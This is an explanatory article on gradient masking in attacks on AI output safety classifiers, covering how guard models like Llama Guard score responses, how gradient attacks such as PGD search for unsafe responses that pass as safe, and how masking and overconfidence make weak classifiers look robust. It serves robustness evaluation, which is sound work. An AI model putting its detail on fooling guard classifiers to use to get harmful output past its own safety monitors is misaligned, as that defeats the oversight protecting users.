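# Gradient masking in attacks on AI output safety classifiers

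## How safety classifiers screen AI outputs and how gradient attacks test them

An output safety classifier is a model that reads what an AI system has produced and decides whether it violates a content policy. Companies that run chatbots put these classifiers between the chatbot and the user to block responses such as instructions for building a weapon. Researchers test how hard a classifier is to fool by attacking it. Many of their attacks use the classifier's gradients to compute which small change to the input would push it toward the wrong verdict, make that change, and repeat. When such an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or its gradients may not help the attack find the inputs that would fool it. The second case, called gradient masking, can make a weak classifier look strong.

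### One response through a guard model

For text, the usual output classifier is a guard model, which is a language model trained to judge the safety of prompts, responses or both. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. Its input is a single text with four parts (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). The first part is an instruction that specifies whether to judge the user's messages or the chatbot's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of violation categories with a plain description of each. The third is the conversation. The fourth is the required output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second.

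In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot replies that they should go to the zoo and steal one. The guard checks this reply against a policy that includes a category for criminal planning.

Like any language model, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a logit is the raw score a model gives to a token before it turns scores into probabilities.) Both verdict words are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the decision sits in two logits at one position, and the rest of the vocabulary can drop out. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write this step as a renormalisation over the verdict tokens alone:

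p(unsafe | X, R) = exp(z_unsafe) / ( exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe) )

Here X is the user's prompt, R the chatbot's response, and z a logit. If the tiger exchange gives z_unsafe = 2.0 and z_safe = 0.5 (invented numbers), the formula gives 0.82. Only the difference between the two logits matters. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 5 gives 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995. Liu and colleagues found that real guards are overconfident, so their scores are often at that upper end.

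Different guards use different verdict words. Google's ShieldGemma outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether a text violates a principle. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma team, 2024) adds two adjustable constants to the formula above, one for temperature and one for uncertainty. The team computed its benchmark scores with values that leave the formula unchanged.

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn the classifier's probability into a decision. The tiger response, at 0.82, would be blocked with a threshold of 0.5 but sent with a threshold of 0.9. The choice usually depends more on harmless traffic than on attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set the thresholds of several experimental classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

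The verdict also depends on the policy text. Inan and colleagues trained the classifier to follow the policy by deleting the violated category from it in some training examples and changing the label to "safe". An "unsafe" verdict therefore means unsafe under the policy supplied, and an evaluator who changes that policy is effectively testing a different classifier.

Newer guards depart from this template in ways that affect gradients. Chat services show text as the model writes it, so a guard that waits for the last word gives its verdict too late. The Qwen Team therefore released two versions of its guard, one that writes a verdict and one with a small extra classification layer that scores each token as it arrives (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). HaloGuard 2.0 also scores every token. According to its developers, it stops the stream if one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or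 two in a row reach 0.70 (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, *HaloGuard 2.0*, 2026). The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) writes out a numeric risk score. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) still treats predicting a verdict token as the standard approach, although it proposes a different method.

Large deployments often chain classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues tested a low-compute first stage that screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to a more accurate second stage. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, OpenAI runs a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model to catch biological misuse. An attacker of such a system faces several scores and thresholds, so testing one component covers only part of the system.

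### Prompt classification and response classification

In the tiger example, Inan and colleagues label the user's question "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger is no crime, and the chatbot's answer "unsafe". Judging the question is called prompt classification, and judging the answer is called response classification. Liu and colleagues write the guard's estimate as p(Y | X) for a prompt X and p(Y | X, R) for a response R, where Y is the verdict. Guard developers also word the two tasks differently. ShieldGemma's instruction for prompts also covers requests that merely seek a violation, and Qwen3Guard has a "jailbreak" category (attempts to override a model's instructions) that applies only to inputs.

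In prompt classification, the attacker writes the text that the guard judges. In response classification, the attacker writes only the prompt, and the guard judges the chatbot's response. The attacker can influence that response only through the chatbot, which breaks the gradient path from the guard's output back to the prompt. Research on adversarial attacks has mostly not dealt with this problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that the field commonly assumes, often without saying so, that an attacker can edit the classifier's input features directly. They name language modelling as a domain where this assumption is questionable. An evaluator who edits the response word by word is therefore testing the guard against a stronger attacker than any outside user.

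Prompt and response screening aren't fully separate, because most guards read the prompt as context for the response. Some responses make no sense without the prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had exploited this against a classifier that saw only outputs. They compared the older system, which had separate classifiers for input and output, with a single classifier that read the output together with its input. Human red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new system's lower rate is consistent with the missing context having been a weakness, though the ratio between the rates is rough because one of them rests on only two vulnerabilities.

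Reading the prompt has a price, though: the attacker's own words now enter the guard. A guard may even lean on them entirely. Lenin and colleagues built pairs in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe response, so that only the response can settle the verdict, and their first-phase guard got both right in just 13.9% of pairs. It was mostly classifying prompts under another name. (They then retrained it to correct this. The figure is the developer's own.)

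### Who the attacker is and what he knows

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its true label has not changed. To keep the true label the same, image researchers usually require the altered image x′ to lie within a small distance ε of the original x. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, which in an image is a pixel value (Serban, Poll and Visser, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, 2020).

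Closeness is a poor criterion for text, where one added "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection as a case where the change need not be small, but the altered program has to evade the detector and still do its damage. Attacking an output classifier is much more like that, because the altered response must still violate the policy, and someone has to check that it does. The attacker also wants only one kind of error, an unsafe response that passes as safe.

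These assumptions about the attacker's goal and permitted changes are part of what security researchers call a threat model, which also specifies what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and see what comes back, which may be a probability, only a verdict, or less. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that papers use these terms in slightly different ways, and proposes that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries.

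Outsiders have white-box access to some guard models but not others. Anyone can download Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard and compute gradients. Anthropic keeps the weights of its classifiers private, so outsiders have black-box access at best, while the company's own evaluators can work white-box. An outsider can also try a transfer attack, which means computing the attack on an available model and then applying it to the private one. Serban and colleagues report that an input that fools one model can also fool another that is built quite differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives transferability its own heading in its taxonomy of attacks, next to white-box and black-box evasion.

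### Projected gradient descent

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a classifier is on one input. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For an unsafe response, the loss is −ln p(unsafe), which is near 0 when p(unsafe) is near 1 and grows without limit as p(unsafe) approaches 0. Training lowers the loss by changing the classifier's parameters, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. To choose that change, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each input coordinate increases.

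A gradient-based attack is a search for adversarial examples that uses this list. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness testing. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

where xₜ is the input after t steps, y the true label, L the loss, ∇ₓ L its gradient with respect to the input, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is exactly zero). Π is the projection: if a step has left the allowed region around the original input, Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed point. Despite the "descent" in the name, the attack climbs the loss.

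Suppose a toy classifier takes two input coordinates, a and b, and its logit difference (unsafe minus safe) is 2a + b − 2. The attack starts from an unsafe input at (1.0, 0.8) and can move each coordinate by at most 0.3. The step size is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. At the start, the logit difference is 0.8, so p(unsafe) is 0.69. The gradient of the loss is (−0.62, −0.31). Both components are negative, so the attack lowers both coordinates.

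| Step | Point | p(unsafe) | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.69 | 0.37 | unsafe |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.60 | unsafe |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.475 | 0.74 | safe |

The second step would have landed on (0.6, 0.4), outside the allowed square, so the projection moved it back to the corner, where the classifier's verdict still flips.

Now suppose the attacker had no gradient and picked points from the allowed square at random. The part of the square where the classifier errs is a small triangle in that corner, with 1/144 of the total area. He would need 144 tries on average, against two steps for PGD. And this is with two coordinates. In a guard model the natural coordinates are the entries of the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens, and a single response has many thousands of them. (Getting from a shifted embedding back to actual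 words is a separate problem.)

Gradients are useful because they make the search for a worst case efficient. Evaluators want the worst case because an attacker won't pick inputs at random, but they usually can't compute it exactly for realistic models. Random sampling can easily miss it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input coordinate and takes an amount of computation comparable to computing the verdict.

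PGD takes little compute, but it only climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and may miss higher ones. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. These were 2017 classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so applying the result to today's guard models is an inference.

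### Two measures of success

Evaluators report the outcome of an attack as either adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack, or attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack makes the classifier err. The two figures often don't add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 unsafe responses before an attack and 45 after it. Adversarial accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if only the 90 responses caught before the attack are counted, and 55% if every final miss counts. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input has to be classified correctly, so readers have to check the denominator when comparing two figures.

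Both measures depend on the attack as well as the classifier. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network for small photographs kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. Any error an attack finds is real, but finding none is very weak evidence that none exist, so measured adversarial accuracy can overstate robustness against the permitted changes but can't understate it.

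Many published tests of guard models use a fixed set of prompts and don't search for inputs that fool the guard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data. Both scores are averages over prompts chosen in advance, so neither estimates what a determined search would find.

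When an attack targets a whole system, including the chatbot, a low success rate can be misleading because the attack may have degraded the chatbot's answers. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks on language models, reports that Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests but to only 24.8% on average after attacks had rewritten them. Cunningham and colleagues found a related effect on harmless material, where two attack methods cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An attack on an output classifier should therefore count as a success only if the response that got through was still harmful.

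Gradient attacks assume that the gradient points in a useful direction. This requires a usable derivative at every step from the loss back to the text, which can fail in four places: the confidence score, a non-differentiable step, the rounding of the model's numbers, and any randomness the classifier adds.

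## What gradient masking is and how it differs from robustness

Gradient masking occurs when inputs that would fool a classifier exist, but the classifier's gradients don't help an attack find them. A classifier is robust if no permitted change to an input would fool it, regardless of its gradients.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. A slight change to the input usually leaves the closest example the same, so the output doesn't change and an attacker has no gradient to follow. Inputs that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can often find them by attacking a smooth model that behaves similarly.

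Later definitions cover more than missing gradients. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small or noisy, or that point the wrong way, and says a defender may cause masking without knowing it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking as occurring when the local gradient doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples, so even a large, noise-free gradient can be masked.

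### A staircase classifier

Suppose a toy output classifier takes a single number x between 0 and 1, uses x as its score, and blocks the response if the score is above 0.5. One unsafe response has x = 0.53, and it would still be unsafe if x moved by up to 0.05 either way. PGD changes x to increase the loss, −ln x, which rises as x falls. With a step size of 0.02, it moves x from 0.53 to 0.51 to 0.49, and the response gets through.

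Now let the classifier round its score up to the next tenth:

score(x) = ceil(10x) / 10

This score is a step function. It stays at 0.6 for some distance on both sides of x = 0.53, so the slope there is zero. PGD therefore stays at 0.53 however many steps it runs.

The two classifiers give the same verdict on every input. Both block when x is above 0.5 and pass everything else, so they are equally robust, and both wrongly pass 0.49. Rounding removed the slope without changing any of the wrong verdicts. An attacker could run PGD on the unrounded classifier and use the result against the rounded one. He could even guess, since a fifth of the permitted interval (0.48 to 0.58) gives the wrong verdict.

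If the unrounded classifier blocked everything above 0.4, it would be robust on the permitted interval. PGD would have a slope to follow and would move x down to 0.48, the interval's edge. The classifier would still block the response, because every value in the interval is above 0.4.

The staircase example comes from Goodfellow, whose version had 255 steps, enough that the model loses only some precision to rounding. He used it as a counterexample to CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from the gradients at many random points. Those points would almost surely all fall on flat parts of the staircase, so CLEVER would rate a fragile model as highly robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up 1% of the width, the slope is still zero at 99% of points. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues in reply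 that sampling widely probably avoids masking confined to a small region, but accepts that rounded inputs need separate treatment.

### From a failed attack to a claim of robustness

"The attack failed, so the classifier is robust" sounds like one step. Written out, it needs at least four premises:

1. The attacker could compute the classifier's gradient.
2. If there were an adversarial example within the permitted changes, the gradient would lead towards it.
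3. The attack followed the gradient for long enough, with suitable settings.
4. The attack found no adversarial example.

We can conclude that no adversarial example exists only if all four premises are true. Gradient masking makes the premise about where the gradient leads false, but the other three can still be true. In the staircase example, the attacker had the gradient, could run PGD for as long as he liked, and found nothing.

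Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turn this into a question for evaluators: if the model did have adversarial inputs, would this evaluation detect them? They call the shortfall obscurity:

obscurity to an attack = true adversarial risk − risk measured with that attack

Adversarial risk is the average loss when each input is replaced by the worst permitted version of it. If each error counts as 1, the staircase has a true risk of 1 on the example input and a measured risk of 0 under PGD, so its obscurity, the difference between the two, is 1. The robust classifier scores 0 on all three. Any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the true risk, and therefore on the obscurity.

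An attack can also fail because the search was poor, even when nothing masks the gradients. Uesato and colleagues examined a denoiser, a network that cleans up an image before the classifier sees it, which had won a 2017 competition for defences. Its developers had tested it by computing an attack on the undefended classifier and transferring it to the defended one. When Uesato and colleagues replicated this test, the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy. But the denoiser and classifier together form an ordinary differentiable network, and running PGD on the combined network cut accuracy to 0%. The original test had never computed the combined network's gradient, which was not masked. An attack can also fail because it uses too few steps or a badly chosen step size, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists such weak configurations as a separate pitfall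 from masking.

An attack can also fail because the attacker has no access to the gradient. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only the labels that the services returned. Amazon's was a logistic regression, which is very smooth, but the team didn't have its parameters. They trained a substitute model with 800 queries and attacked that. Of the resulting images, 96.19% fooled Amazon's model and 88.94% fooled Google's. Amazon's gradients were hidden rather than masked, because anyone with the parameters could have used them. Similarly, an outsider's failed attack on a guard model with private weights doesn't show whether the model's gradients are useful.

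### Masking by design and masking by training

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built, whether or not its creator meant to obscure the gradient. The paper identifies three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect gradients caused by a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, or by numerical instability. An attacker can often get around this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients.

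A defence that adds randomness when it classifies an input produces stochastic gradients. The gradient for one random draw may not work for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next pass. The derivative of such a chain is a product with one factor per pass, so it can become too small or too large to be much use in an attack. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. If the loop leaves certain inputs unchanged, the attacker can use a change of variables to search only among those inputs, and the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

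Training can also produce masking unintentionally. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. Generating these examples with many gradient steps takes a lot of compute, so developers have often used just one step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that such training can reach a low loss in two ways. The model can become robust, or its loss can curve so sharply around each training input that a single step along the gradient raises it only slightly.

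A large photo classifier showed gradient masking. Without an attack, it got 22.0% of images wrong. A one-step attack using the classifier's own gradient raised its error rate to only 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for an ordinarily trained model. The same attack computed on a different model, with no knowledge of the target, raised it to 36.3%. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised it to 64.8%, while following the gradient for two steps raised it to only 58.3%. This means that the gradient near the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The problem was the gradient's direction rather than its size, since its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary model.

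Masking of this kind can begin partway through training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that one-step and iterative attacks raise the loss by similar amounts at first, but by very different amounts later. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, cites work that attributes masking in TRADES, another form of adversarial training, to hyperparameters. Tramèr and colleagues consider their results independent of the application. A guard model trained on examples from an attack that takes little compute could plausibly develop the same masking, but this is an inference from image classifiers.

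### The ICLR 2018 case study

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were presented as having white-box robustness but had no mathematical proof of it. All nine were for image classifiers, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

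| Defence | What it does | Type of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance to neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
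| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Rebuilds the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's adversarial examples | None | 15% |

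(The rows cover different datasets and sizes of change, so they don't rank the defences.)

Some of the original claims had been much higher. The PixelDefend paper reported 46%, and the thermometer encoding paper reported 50%, or 80% with adversarial training. The new attack reduced the combination to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined model had trained against a weak attack and couldn't cope with a stronger one. Masking had apparently weakened the attacks used in training as well as those used in testing.

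By contrast, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of a model adversarially trained with PGD below the claimed level. Uesato and colleagues tested a similar model with an attack that uses no gradients. The model kept 51% accuracy against that attack and 47% against PGD, and the gradient-free attack succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. If the gradients had been masked, we would expect the gradient-free attack to do better than PGD, though Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive". The model's robustness was still modest, since it misclassified more than half of the images under PGD.

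One entry in the case study later needed a correction. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Carlini's re-implementation of the defence had failed to average outputs over many random passes. With that step restored, the published attack no longer worked, even with more than 10,000 iterations. They noticed that adversarial examples from the undefended model fooled the defended one more often than the direct attack did, which suggested masking. A repaired attack using BPDA cut accuracy to 0.1%, which showed that the defence was broken, although the published evidence for this had been wrong for two years.

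The seven-out-of-nine figure covers image defences from one 2018 conference, so it doesn't estimate how many guard models mask their gradients. Masking has persisted since then. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found significant masking in a newer image defence, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports obfuscated gradients in the model it proposes. Its evaluation therefore runs several attacks, including a gradient-free one, and takes the lowest accuracy. Privacy researchers have found the same problem in defences against the reconstruction of training data. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), defences that alter gradients can make the directions that reveal data harder to find without necessarily removing them.

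### Masking as a matter of degree

Measurements show that gradient masking is a matter of degree. Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss that a one-step attack reached as a percentage of the loss that an iterative attack reached. It was 19% for the ordinary photo classifier and 7% for the one trained on one-step examples. Adding adversarial examples from other models to the training data, which the model being trained could not weaken, raised the figure to 13% or 18%, depending on the mix.

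*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), a rough preprint, proposes treating masking as a quantity and tests several measures of it on 25 classifiers of small photographs. One of the two that worked best is the cosine similarity between the change made by a one-step attack and the change made by PGD, a multi-step attack. It is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the first gradient is informative, the two changes should point in similar directions. The table shows five of the classifiers. Its strongest test is AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to masking.

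| Classifier | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Trained on one-step examples, normal run | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Trained on one-step examples, collapsed run | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
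| Ordinary training, no defence | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

The two runs on one-step examples used the same attack and the same size of change in training. Gomes describes this kind of training as extremely unstable, and the model from the collapsed run looks strong under a one-step attack but has no robustness.

A low similarity score can't by itself show that a defence has masked gradients, though, because the undefended classifier scores as low as the collapsed one. Gomes accepts that scores also vary with a network's architecture and have to be compared with those of a robust model of the same kind.

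Adversarial Interpolation's similarity of 0.45 suggests milder masking than in the collapsed run. But an evaluator who relied on PGD would immediately see through the collapsed run, but would overstate Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy by at least 34.5 points. The similarity measure treats PGD's direction as correct, so it can miss masking that also misleads PGD. A single score per classifier is therefore probably too simple, because how much masking matters depends on the attack. Uesato and colleagues' definition of obscurity already allows for this, since it is relative to a particular attack.

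## Overconfident classifiers and vanishing gradients

A classifier can mask its gradients by being very confident. The staircase classifier had flat steps because it rounded its score. A probability very close to 1 is almost flat too, since even a fairly large change in the logits hardly changes it. An attack that follows the slope of that probability therefore gets a very small gradient, which computer arithmetic can round to zero.

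### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

Take a guard model with two verdict logits, z_unsafe and z_safe. For an unsafe response, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −ln p(unsafe) = −z_unsafe + ln( exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe) )

The input x affects this loss only through the logits. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient into two parts: how the loss changes with each logit, and how each logit changes with the input. Differentiating with respect to the logits gives

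∂L/∂z_unsafe = p(unsafe) − 1

∂L/∂z_safe = p(safe) − 0

Both results are a probability minus a label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. This difference is the error signal for that logit. The rates at which the logits change with the input form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, with one row per logit and one column per input coordinate. If p is the list of probabilities and y the list of labels, the whole gradient is

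∇ₓ L = Jᵀ (p − y)

This holds for any number of classes. With only two, p(safe) equals 1 − p(unsafe), and the formula simplifies to

∇ₓ L = −(1 − p(unsafe)) · ∇ₓ( z_unsafe − z_safe )

The gradient points in the direction that closes the gap between the logits, and its length is proportional to the probability of the wrong verdict. In the toy classifier attacked earlier with PGD, the logit gap was 2a + b − 2 and p(unsafe) was 0.69, so the wrong verdict had probability 0.31. Multiplying the gap's slopes, 2 and 1, by −0.31 gives the gradient from that example, (−0.62, −0.31).

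Suppose p(unsafe) is 0.9999, a logit gap of 9.2. An attacker who tries to lower the "unsafe" score by raising L gets an error signal of size 0.0001. If he instead tries to raise the "safe" score, by treating "safe" as the label and lowering −ln p(safe), the error signal is 0.9999. With two classes, both attacks move the input in the same direction, but the second attack's gradient is 9,999 times as long. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the tiny gradient comes from the attacker's choice of loss.

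### From a small gradient to a zero

A small gradient does not by itself weaken PGD. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of −0.000062 leads to the same step as an entry of −0.62. An attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient would take a step 10,000 times smaller for the first entry. But PGD does not move a coordinate whose gradient is exactly zero.

Zeros appear because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. Software usually computes p(unsafe) by dividing through by the larger exponential, which makes the denominator 1 + exp(−gap). At a gap of 17, exp(−17) is about 0.00000004. That is less than half the spacing, so the sum rounds to 1, p(unsafe) comes out as exactly 1, and the error signal p(unsafe) − 1 is exactly 0. The same calculation gives the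 cut-off for other formats:

| Number format | Spacing just above 1 | Logit gap beyond which the "unsafe" signal is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻¹⁰ | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²³ | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵² | 36.7 |

The error signal for the "safe" score stays nonzero at much larger gaps because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1. At a gap of 17, the gradient therefore still pushes the "safe" score up but no longer pushes the "unsafe" score down, so the attack's direction is also wrong. A classifier that computes a single logit and converts it directly into a probability loses its entire gradient at once.

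Rounding also distorts the gradient before it reaches zero. At a gap of 15, the true error signal for the "unsafe" score is 0.000000306, but 32-bit arithmetic returns 0.000000358, which is 17% too large. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies such errors as a key reason why PGD with cross-entropy overestimates robustness. Each number format has a fixed maximum rounding error, so the error can become a larger share of the gradient as the gradient shrinks.

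*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated the effect on a published defence for a classifier of small photographs. On images that the model classified correctly, the gradient was zero at almost every coordinate, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Croce and Hein then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change any predicted class. This alone restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate measurement of robustness.

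Gradient masking can occur even in classifiers that weren't designed to resist attacks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks in the ordinary way to decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper was marked or blank. Against three of the networks, standard white-box attacks failed on some images even with no limit on the size of the change. These failures can't be evidence of robustness, because an unlimited change could turn a blank bubble into a marked one. The attacks failed because numerical instability caused the software to compute gradients of zero. Guard models also usually choose between two verdicts, and their developers could produce the same masking without intending any defence.

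### The same text classifier with rescaled logits

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on text in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They used temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same positive number T and so leaves the predicted class unchanged. A T below 1 widens the gaps between logits and raises confidence, while a T above 1 does the opposite.

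The paper tests three small language models, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, each trained as a text classifier. It uses six datasets in total, three of them for the rescaling experiments: film reviews to sort into positive and negative, tweets to sort by emotion, and news articles to sort by topic.

The experiments used four attacks. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. TextFooler and PWWS use the classifier's output to estimate how much each word matters, then replace influential words to try to change the verdict, all without computing gradients. BAE is also a black-box attack.

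For the main test, Raina and colleagues took an ordinary DeBERTa classifier for film reviews, which was right on 88.96% of unaltered reviews. They scaled up its logits, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Adversarial accuracy changed as follows:

| Attack | Original classifier | Logits scaled up | Scaled up, attacked after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
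| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Like the rounded staircase classifier, this classifier gave the same verdicts as before, so its true robustness could not have changed, even though it seemed almost three times as robust under the PWWS attack.

For the last column, Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that best fit the classifier's confidence to a set of labelled, unaltered reviews. They ran the attacks on this recalibrated copy, then counted the errors that the overconfident classifier made on the resulting texts.

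The other datasets and models showed the same general pattern to varying degrees. The news classifier's adversarial accuracy under PWWS rose from 42.25% to 88.21%, close to its 93.75% accuracy on unaltered articles. The emotion classifier's adversarial accuracy rose only from 11.80% to 28.85%.

Attacks that never compute a gradient also failed. To see why, Raina and colleagues compared how PWWS and TextFooler ranked the words of each review by influence before and after the logits were scaled up. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. Rounding probably explains much of this change. With two classes and unlimited precision, rescaling would change how far the probability falls when a word is removed, but not which word makes it fall furthest. When many of those probabilities round to 1, the words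 tie and their order no longer reflects their influence. An evaluator who compares a gradient attack with a score-based one could therefore miss this kind of masking, because the same saturation can weaken both.

Extremely low confidence also interfered with the attacks, though much less. When Raina and colleagues scaled the film review classifier's logits down until its average confidence was 50.00007%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Ordinary recalibration barely helped the attack, leaving accuracy at 31.52%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered accuracy to 21.98%, which shows that calibration can miss a useful temperature.

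### Overconfidence as a side effect of training

Scaling up a classifier's logits before testing it normally serves only to fake robustness, but Raina and colleagues found the same overconfidence arising unintentionally in DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training. DDi-AT had shown promise on images and seemed to work very well on film reviews, with 61.07% adversarial accuracy under the PWWS attack and an average confidence of 99.97%. After recalibration, its adversarial accuracy dropped to 23.08%, less than three points above the ordinary classifier's.

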